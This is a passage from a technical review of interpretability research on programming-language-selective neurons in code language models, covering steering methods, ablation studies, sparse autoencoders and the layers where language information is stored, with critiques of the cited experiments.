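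*Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* removes both obstacles. It trains all three weight vectors of each LAPE neuron directly, on up to 100 million tokens of text in the target language, and freezes everything else. Across 12 languages, including Welsh, Maltese and Nepali, this worked better on target-language tasks than LoRA, full fine-tuning or training an equal number of random neurons. General ability in Llama 3.1 8B barely changed, with an average score of 63.1 before training and 63.0 after.

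The random control makes this a much better test than the one on code, but the random neurons came evenly from all layers, while most of LAPE's came from the upper layers, where the largest weight changes also occurred. Some of the advantage may come from training upper layers. The two papers on natural languages don't contradict each other, since training a neuron can improve a model's Welsh even if that neuron doesn't help transfer skills learned in English to Welsh. For code, the missing experiment is to train PLS units and random units from the same layers on the same examples, with several runs of each and a few hundred test problems per language.

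### A single unit for C++

Steering does not require training the model's weights. In *Steering Conceptual Bias via Transformer Latent-Subspace Activation*, Sharma and Raman (2025) wanted models to write more C++, which scientific software often uses. They wrote 84 programming tasks that named no language, such as solving a system of equations by the Gauss-Seidel method, and sampled 25 answers to each from five instruction-tuned models. In every model, C++ was the main choice for less than 5% of tasks. The larger Llama preferred Python, for example, and one of the Qwen models preferred Julia.

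To find a neuron to edit, they combined each neuron's gate and linear input weights into one vector and multiplied it by the output matrix that the logit lens uses. They looked for the neuron that gave the token for C++ the highest probability relative to its 100 most likely tokens. In Llama 3.2 3B, this was neuron 6,859 in layer 27, the last layer. They raised its activation by a fixed amount and changed nothing else.

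C++ had accounted for less than 10% of answers on any task. After the edit it dominated almost all of them, often at close to 100%. Raising the neuron they had found for Python produced Python almost every time. When the prompt restricted the model to C++ or Python, it already chose C++ in about 73% of answers, and the edit raised this to between 80% and 100% on almost every task. (The paper gives two different accounts of the model's original preference, with Python at 70–80% in one place and Java as the main choice for 76% of tasks in another, but C++ is rare in both.)

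A neuron in the last layer can change the language of the model's answer without contributing to the rest of the program. The model's answers start with a marker that names the language of the code, so a neuron that makes `cpp` the most likely token at that point determines the language. The model then writes the program in C++ as it would if a user had typed the marker. A large effect on the choice of language is therefore poor evidence that the neuron helps the model write C++.

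Sharma and Raman didn't test whether the programs worked. The C++ program they show for the Gauss-Seidel task calculates a solution in a local variable and never returns it. The edit may not have caused this error, since the unedited model's Python program also implements the method incorrectly.

The single-neuron edit was fragile, because the best neuron to edit and the amount its activation had to rise depended strongly on the model and the wording of the prompt. Sharma and Raman argue that large models seldom represent a concept in one neuron, and that neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The selection method may also be part of the problem. It uses a neuron's input weights, which determine what the neuron responds to, but the output weights determine which tokens it promotes, and the two need not match.

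### Trained probes

Sharma and Raman next tried to adjust many units at once. For each training task, they prompted Llama 3.2 3B once for C++ and once for Python, and recorded the difference in attention activations at every layer. They sorted these differences into four clusters and computed the average direction of each. At each layer, a small linear classifier, called a probe, assigned a new prompt to a cluster, and the method added that cluster's direction. They refined the probes by gradient descent while adding the directions, and kept the model's weights fixed.

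Refinement raised the probes' average accuracy from 40.5% to 55.6%. The largest gain was in layers 0 to 6, where accuracy rose from zero to 61.5%. These figures measure how well the probes sort prompts into clusters, not how often the steered model wrote C++.

The scores for the early layers also suggest that those probes learned nothing about the prompts. Holding out 30% of 84 tasks leaves about 26 for testing, and an accuracy of 61.5% is 16 out of 26. A probe that put every task in the largest cluster would reach that accuracy if 16 of the test tasks belonged there. Its F1 score would be 0.76 for that cluster and zero for the rest. If the test tasks come from three clusters, the average is 0.254, which is the score Sharma and Raman report. In Llama 3.3 70B, where they used three clusters, refinement raised accuracy from 6.3% to 19.1%, still below the 33% that random guessing would give.

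The idea of adding a difference between two languages is sounder than this test of it. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, used a simpler version without clusters or probes. They averaged the residual stream over the last few tokens of prompts that asked for one language, did the same for the other language, and subtracted:

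v = μ(C++) − μ(Python)

They then added αv at one layer for every token, where α sets the strength. They chose the layer using half the prompts and tested it on the other half.

Steering shifted CodeGemma 7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama 3.1 8B between Python and C++ when the prompt named neither, and often had an effect even when the prompt asked for the other language. Llama was the hardest of the three to steer, and Python was easier to induce than C++. In a test on plotting libraries, setting α too high made the output repetitive or incomplete. Rahman and colleagues used another model to judge which language each answer was in and did not run the code, so their results also show more about which language a model chooses than about how well it can use that language.

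### Language, function and strategy as separate parts

Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, ran the code their steered models wrote. They also tested whether an edit that turns Java into Rust for one function does the same for a function that wasn't used to make the edit, as it should if the model represents the language separately from the task. This is a stricter test than checking whether the model prefers one language.

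They describe a model's state after it has read a request as a sum:

Z(f, λ, s) ≈ Z₀ + Z_F(f) + Z_L(λ) + Z_S(s)

Here f is the function the program should compute, λ is the programming language and s is the strategy, either iteration or recursion. Z₀ is whatever all requests have in common. If the sum is accurate, changing the language while keeping the function and strategy fixed always changes the state by the same amount:

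Z(f, λ*, s) − Z(f, λ, s) ≈ Z_L(λ*) − Z_L(λ)

Nothing on the right depends on f or s. One can therefore estimate the edit from other functions, by averaging over them:

Δ_L = average over functions f′ of [Z̄(f′, λ*) − Z̄(f′, λ)]

where Z̄ is the average state over prompts with that function and language. Suppose the aim is to change a request for a digit sum from Java to Rust. The edit comes from requests for digit products and other functions in Java and Rust, and the digit sum is left out. An edit to the function works the same way, with the recipient's language left out.

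Christensen and colleagues ended every prompt with the same formatting instruction, at the same token positions, so that they would know where to apply the edit. They let the model read the whole prompt, then blocked later tokens from attending to the task description. If the model can still write the program, the positions of the formatting instruction must contain information about the task. Z is the set of keys and values at those positions, the vectors that later tokens use to read from earlier ones through attention.

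They tested the edits in three situations:

- **Transport** replaces one part of a complete request, such as the language, and should preserve the rest.
- **Installation** supplies a part that the prompt left out.
- **Composition** starts from a prompt that names neither function nor language and adds an edit for each.

Christensen and colleagues screened 26 models on 310 combinations of task and language. They chose Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-27B, the three that performed best without access to the description. They added RWKV-7 13B, a recurrent model, which keeps what it has read in a fixed-size state. The main tests used ten languages and four functions on the digits of a number: their sum, their product, the sum of their squares and the count of even digits. Python was never the recipient, because the models write it by default. That left 36 trials per condition, or 72 where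 strategy was involved. A program had to pass six tests and use the intended language, function or strategy.

Edits estimated from other contexts generally had most of the effect of edits estimated from the recipient's own context. With a function edit and a language edit combined, the models also did well at writing the right function in the right language from a prompt that mentioned neither. Adding a strategy edit made success much less common.

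Other experiments in the paper measured how well such states transfer. In one, the model read a single program. The researchers then copied the resulting state into a prompt that contained no program and asked for a different language. This produced a correct program in 263 of 282 cases for Gemma-4-31B and in all 307 for RWKV-7, counting only language pairs that had passed an earlier check. Random noise of the same size never produced a correct program.

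A harder test used edits that modify a function, for example by doubling its result. Each edit came from requests that differed from the recipient in function, language and wording. RWKV-7 succeeded in 111 of 160 cases, Qwen in 88, and the two Gemma models in 71 and 48. Random edits and edits for the wrong modification never produced the target. These controls are more informative than Christensen and colleagues' control model, Pythia 6.9B, which showed no reuse. Pythia had little training on code, so it might have failed regardless of its internal state.

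### Where the sum breaks down

The four functions in the main tests are similar. A Java loop over digits looks much the same whether it computes their product or their sum, so a language edit estimated on digit products doesn't have to generalize far to work on digit sums. The function edits are a stronger test of separation because they cross languages as different as C and Haskell. The main tests also used the same wording in the requests used to estimate an edit and the request it was applied to. When the wording differed, the edits still largely worked, but less often.

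The strategy and language parts are not fully independent either. A strategy edit taken from Haskell sometimes made Gemma write Haskell-style Java, chaining stream operations where it would normally have used a loop. Christensen and colleagues therefore treat the sum of the two parts as the dominant part of the state and allow for an extra term that depends on strategy and language together.

The same edits mostly failed in Mistral Small 3.2. This doesn't show that Mistral lacks separate parts, because it may keep the information somewhere other than the end of the prompt. A small synthetic experiment in the paper supports this caution. Transformers that could attend only to the last eight tokens passed the composition test 99% of the time, compared with 9% for transformers that could attend to everything, even though both predicted the data almost equally well.

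What a model learns from fine-tuning on one language can carry over to others, which bears on the neuron-guided method. Christensen and colleagues trained models on nine Python examples of one invented function, such as `vantril`, which counts the distinct digits in a number. The capable models could then write the function in several languages they had not seen it in, while Pythia learned it only in Python. Yin and colleagues' results may show the same effect, since tuning Llama on Go raised its Python score from 36% to at least 42% with both methods, although a change of that size could be chance.

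### A direction made of many neurons

Steering with a vector and steering with neurons are not opposites. Raising a neuron's activation adds a multiple of its output vector to the residual stream, so raising a set of neurons also adds a direction. When Tang and colleagues made Llama 2 answer in Indonesian by raising its Indonesian neurons, they were adding a direction built from a few selective neurons in each layer. A difference of averages has no such restriction. For one feed-forward block, the average difference in output between Go and Java is

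v = Σ (āᵢ(Go) − āᵢ(Java)) wᵢ

where āᵢ is neuron i's average activation in each language, taken as the full product of gate and linear input, and wᵢ is its output vector. Every neuron whose average differs at all contributes.

Many small differences in activation can add up to more than one large difference. Suppose one neuron averages 2 on Go and 0 on Java, and its output vector has a component of 1 along the direction that marks Go, so it contributes 2 to the difference between the languages along that direction. Another 10,000 neurons average 0.51 on Go and 0.50 on Java, each with a component of 0.1. Each contributes only 0.001, but together they contribute 10. A search for selective neurons would find the first neuron but miss the other 10,000, which supply five sixths of the signal.

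A model can therefore represent a language as a direction across many neurons, whether or not any of them are selective. This would explain how language edits can work in models where no single neuron reliably controls the language. It also fits the damage that Yin and colleagues caused by removing PLS units, because a few strongly selective neurons may supply an important part of the direction, or may take it as input and convert it into Go syntax.

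None of these steering studies measured how much of a language's direction comes from its selective neurons. One could split v into the selected neurons' part and the remainder, scale both to the same length, and steer with each. If the selected part alone made a model write working Go, single neurons would be a good way to control the output language after all. If the remainder worked just as well, the language signal would be spread across many neurons, and the selected ones would only be the easiest to detect.

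## Why a selective neuron need not be a specialist

A neuron can respond far more to Go than to any other language and still not be a Go specialist. The model may work almost as well without it, the neuron may respond to something that merely accompanies Go code, or it may have other functions that comparing programming languages can't reveal. Researchers argued about whether selective units matter in image-recognition networks years before anyone looked for neurons specific to programming languages.

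### The dispute over image networks

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured each unit's selectivity with an index adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the image class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. It would also work for programming languages. For example, a neuron that averages 0.60 on Java, 0.55 on C# and 0.05 on each of Python, Go and PHP scores 0.55. Without C#, it scores 0.85, so the index depends on the comparison set, much as LAPE does. The index also assumes that averages are never negative, which is true of the units in these image networks but not of gated neurons.

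Morcos and colleagues then removed units one at a time. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much removing it harms overall performance, but replied that overall performance was the wrong measure. A unit that serves one class in 365 can be vital to that class, yet removing it barely changes the average. In a network that recognised places, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points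 on bedrooms. With 200 test images per class, those two classes account for roughly half of the network's net loss. Selectivity was a good predictor of the largest drop that removing a unit caused in any class.

That class is not always the one for which the unit is most selective, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, point out. They also argue that removing single units can't settle the matter. If several units do the same job, removing any one of them has little effect, and removal can't show whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. They therefore changed the training, adding the average selectivity μ_SI of all units to the loss:

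loss = classification loss − α · μ_SI

Penalising selectivity during training on CIFAR-10 cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. On a harder set of images, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Rewarding selectivity always lowered accuracy. A network can therefore learn to do without selective units, but one that has learned to use them may still need them.

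The code results partly fit both sides of this dispute. In Llama 3.1, removing a language's LAPE neurons raised perplexity more in that language than in the others on average, as Zhou and colleagues would expect. But when Yin and colleagues ran programs written by the same model, removing the LAPE neurons made no clear difference, even in the target language. This is stronger evidence against the importance of selectivity than anything Morcos and colleagues found, since they looked only at overall performance.

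The PLS ablations seem to favour Zhou and colleagues. Removing Llama's Go units lowered the average score over five languages by 8 points and the Go score by 30. However, PLS selects units partly for their importance. Zhou and colleagues similarly removed the units whose loss most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing ten such units cut accuracy on that class by more than 40%, while removing random units made almost no difference. Neither result shows that selectivity alone predicts damage. To test that in a code model, researchers could remove a few thousand neurons, one at a time or in small groups, and correlate their selectivity for a language with the damage to that language.

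### Things that go with a language

The unit in the places network detects beds rather than bedrooms, which is why removing it impaired recognition of youth hostels more. Neurons selective for a programming language could likewise be detecting features common in that language's files. A "JavaScript neuron" might detect parts of the language's grammar, such as semicolons, keywords and braces, in which case it may help the model write JavaScript. It might instead detect comments, licence notices or subject matter, which are features only of the files that people happened to publish.

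Under LAPE, a neuron that responds to subject matter could easily look language-selective. Suppose 60% of the JavaScript in a sample deals with web pages, compared with 5% of the Java. A neuron that fires on 95% of tokens in code about web pages and 5% of tokens elsewhere has a firing rate of 0.59 in JavaScript and 0.10 in Java. It would pass the threshold that Kargaran and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 and look like a JavaScript neuron. The difference in firing rates would disappear if the programs in both languages did the same things.

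LAPE's firing-rate threshold excludes most neurons with narrower triggers, such as a licence notice at the top of a file. PLS has no minimum firing rate, so it could select a neuron that has a large effect on only a few tokens.

Simple changes to the code would separate these possibilities:

| What the neuron may respond to | Control |
|---|---|
| Subject matter | Use the same programs in every language |
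| Variable and function names | Replace them with random strings |
| Comments and licence notices | Delete them |
| A keyword | Put the word in a string, a comment or a variable name |
| Semicolons | Add them to the ends of lines in Python, which allows them, or drop them from JavaScript, which can usually do without |
| Indentation | Remove it from Java or C++, where it has no effect on the program |

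The two main studies used some of these controls, but not to select neurons. Kargaran and colleagues selected neurons using whole GitHub files and used parallel programs only for alignment and the logit lens. Yin and colleagues used parallel programs and variable renaming only to find their concept layers, and they don't describe the code on which they computed PLS. Neither group mentions removing comments.

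Yin and colleagues' ablation test controls for subject matter, because HumanEval-X uses the same problems in every language. A model without its Go units fails in Go but still succeeds in Java, which could be explained by the loss of neurons that respond to `:=`. Losing neurons that respond to a topic such as web pages can't explain the difference, since the topics are the same in both languages.

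Wilam (2026), in *CSP-Atlas*, applied the keyword control to a small eight-layer model trained only on Python. OpenAI designed it so that most of its units are exactly zero on any given input. For 58 keywords and built-in names, Wilam compared programs that use the word normally with programs in which it appears only as text, as in `x = 42 # break`. The units here are outputs of the feed-forward block, not its hidden neurons.

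In layer 5, counting only strong activations, 10 of the 16 units that responded to one-line constructs such as `break` and `import` did not respond to the word alone. The same was true of 32 of 55 units for constructs such as `for` and `if`, and none of 36 for built-ins such as `print`. With a much lower activation threshold, the first two shares fell to 30% and 9%. Some units therefore respond to more than a keyword, but the control does not rule out other explanations. For example, a `for` loop also has a colon and an indented body, which the comparison programs need not contain, so a unit that detects indented blocks would count as a loop unit. Wilam did not remove any units in this study.

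In a follow-up, *What, Where, and How* (2026), Wilam ran the same comparison on Python and Rust in two ordinary code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. On average, only 7% to 10% of the units that responded to a Python construct did not respond to its keyword alone, compared with 20% to 22% for Rust. Most of these units may be keyword detectors, but in Qwen's later layers almost every unit exceeded the threshold, so many of them probably respond to nearly everything.

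One result from the follow-up is harder to explain by surface features. In Qwen, the sets of units for nine Rust keywords that deal with types and traits (Rust's way of declaring what a type can do) had an average overlap of 0.54, compared with 0.11 for random groups of keywords. Overlap here means shared units divided by all units in either set. The nine keywords look nothing alike, but they often occur close together in code, which could account for part of the overlap.

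### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to Python syntax, academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron could appear perfectly selective for Python in a comparison of five programming languages, because the test contains no Korean. Yin and colleagues accept that some of their neurons may be polysemantic and leave the question to future work.

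The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a model represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Suppose two neurons have to represent three features, with these activations:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Python code | 1 | 1 |
| Korean text | 1 | 0 |
| Academic citations | 0 | 1 |

Suppose one neuron fires on Python and Korean text, and another fires on Python and citations. Later layers can tell the three apart as long as only one is present at a time. If Korean text and citations occur together, both neurons fire, as they do for Python, but this does little harm if it rarely happens. Both neurons would look like Python specialists in a test that contained only code, even though each also responds to something else.

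Because of polysemanticity, removing a Python neuron should also damage the model's performance on other material, such as Korean. The best evidence that this damage is not severe is that when Armstrong and colleagues removed the neurons most active on Python code, the loss on English, Spanish and Chinese barely changed. But the experiment covered only four domains, and the damage could be in material that nobody tested.

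Sparse autoencoders offer a different unit of analysis. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vector x from a much longer list of numbers z:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec, b and c to make x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping almost every entry of z at zero. Each entry of z is called a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction in the model's vector space. In the example above, an ideal autoencoder would turn the two neurons into three features, one each for Python, Korean and citations.

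*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* applies LAPE to such features in Llama 3.2 1B. The autoencoders have about 131,000 features per layer, with at most 32 active on any token. A feature counted as specific to a language if it was active on more than 10% of that language's tokens and in at least 98% of its text samples, and less than half as often in each of the other 14 languages. Only 540 of about two million features met these criteria, mostly in the middle and late layers. Suppressing a language's features raised perplexity mainly in that language. Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, likewise found that removing such features significantly harmed performance in only one language.

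These features may represent single concepts less cleanly than the theory suggests. A language model wrote a description of each of the 540 features, and another used the descriptions to predict where they would be active. The predictions were right about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The description of one English feature mentions idioms, filler words, prepositions, pronouns and conjunctions, and the only single concept that seems to cover all of these is English itself.

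Autoencoders also miss part of what the model represents. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) notes that the rebuilt vector never exactly matches the original, and that no analysis of features can detect what is in the difference. If x has length 10 and the error has length 2, the small missing part could still carry information about language. The autoencoders available for Google's Gemma 2 models were trained mainly on English text, so they may lack features for rarer languages. Each autoencoder also learns its own features, so a Go feature in one model has no ready counterpart in another. Wilam avoids this problem by working with the model's own units.

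Nobody seems to have published a search for features specific to single programming languages. Work on code has used autoencoders for other purposes, such as detecting whether a program is correct or, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025), finding faulty functions. The nearest thing is on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features. It lists a feature in layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B with the automatic label "references to programming or coding languages", which suggests that the feature responds to mentions of programming languages in general. Since features for this model already exist, someone could apply the same entropy method to parallel programs in Go, Java and Python without training anything new.

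### Language information in every layer

Searches for selective neurons find them concentrated in certain layers, but the model's information about language may not be confined to those layers. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, argued that features specific to individual natural languages are represented throughout the model.

Researchers studied Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, and represented each sentence by the average of its token vectors. They computed an average vector for each language from 400,000 European Parliament sentences, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. In the first, middle and last layers, 98% to 99% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language. A simple classifier for about 200 languages also worked almost equally well in all layers, with an average F1 score of 0.91 in the first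 layer and at least 0.88 in every later layer.

Much of the classifier's performance could come from the words themselves. It did best in the first layer, where the vectors still mostly reflect individual tokens. It was almost perfect for Thai, the only language in the data written in Thai script, but scored just 0.76 for Hindi, which shares its script with several other languages.

Another experiment by Martins and Dunn rules this explanation out, at least in part. They collected 70 sentences valid in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as *Este documento será publicado esta semana* ("This document will be published this week"). They put a clearly Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence before each one and averaged only the ambiguous sentence's vectors. This average shifted with the language of the preceding sentence, even though the ambiguous sentence's words stayed the same. The shift was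 smallest in the first and last layers, so the middle layers carry information about language that comes from context.

The same design would work for code. The line `for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++)` is valid in Java, C# and C++. If a neuron fires on this line after a Java class but not after a C# one, the neuron must be responding to the context, not the line. If both contexts implement the same program, the difference is very unlikely to come from subject matter.

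There is already some evidence of the same spread for programming languages. Diera and colleagues used classifiers to identify a program's language almost perfectly at nearly every layer of the models they tested. But a classifier's success shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The information can also be present in every layer even if only a few neurons write it or use it. Martins and Dunn studied whole vectors in one small model and did not test neurons.

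However, if language information is everywhere, a neuron can become selective without doing anything specific to a language. Suppose the sum in a neuron's gate varies evenly between −2 and 0 depending on what the code does, so the neuron never fires. Now suppose its gate weights happen to overlap with the direction that marks Go, which adds 1.2 on every Go token. The neuron then fires on 60% of Go tokens and on nothing else, so LAPE gives it a perfect score. Removing it might harm the model's Go, but calling it a Go detector would leave out that, within Go, whether it fires depends entirely on what the code does.

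### Three models and eleven languages

The two main studies of code neurons cover three models: CodeLlama 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Only Llama 3.1 8B appears in both. The newest model dates from 2024, and two belong to the same family. These methods require public weights, so nothing is known about language-specific neurons in the leading commercial models.

All three are also dense, so every feed-forward neuron processes every token. Many newer models use a mixture of experts, in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many separate feed-forward blocks. A neuron in such a model can be inactive on Java either because its gate's sum is negative or because the router never sends Java tokens to its block. The selectivity could then come from the router rather than from any neuron, and a firing rate would not distinguish between the two.

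Wilam's comparison of Qwen and DeepSeek suggests that findings about constructs are more likely to carry over to other models than findings about layers. The two models were fairly similar in which constructs had units that did not respond to the bare keyword, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the share of such units peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, whichever language Wilam tested. The depths that Kargaran and colleagues report for neurons in two Llama-family models are therefore a poor guide to other models.

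The range of languages is just as narrow. Yin and colleagues tested five, all among the eleven that Kargaran and colleagues used. All eleven are popular, and all but HTML are general-purpose languages whose programs consist mostly of step-by-step instructions. Neither study includes a functional language such as Haskell or a query language such as SQL. The unusual syntax of these languages might give them clearer neurons than Java or C# have. TypeScript would be a harder test because almost every JavaScript program is also valid TypeScript. A neuron could separate the two only by what people tend to write in each. Neither study covers rare languages, and a model that has seen little code in a rare language may rely mostly on neurons it learned for a more common, related one.
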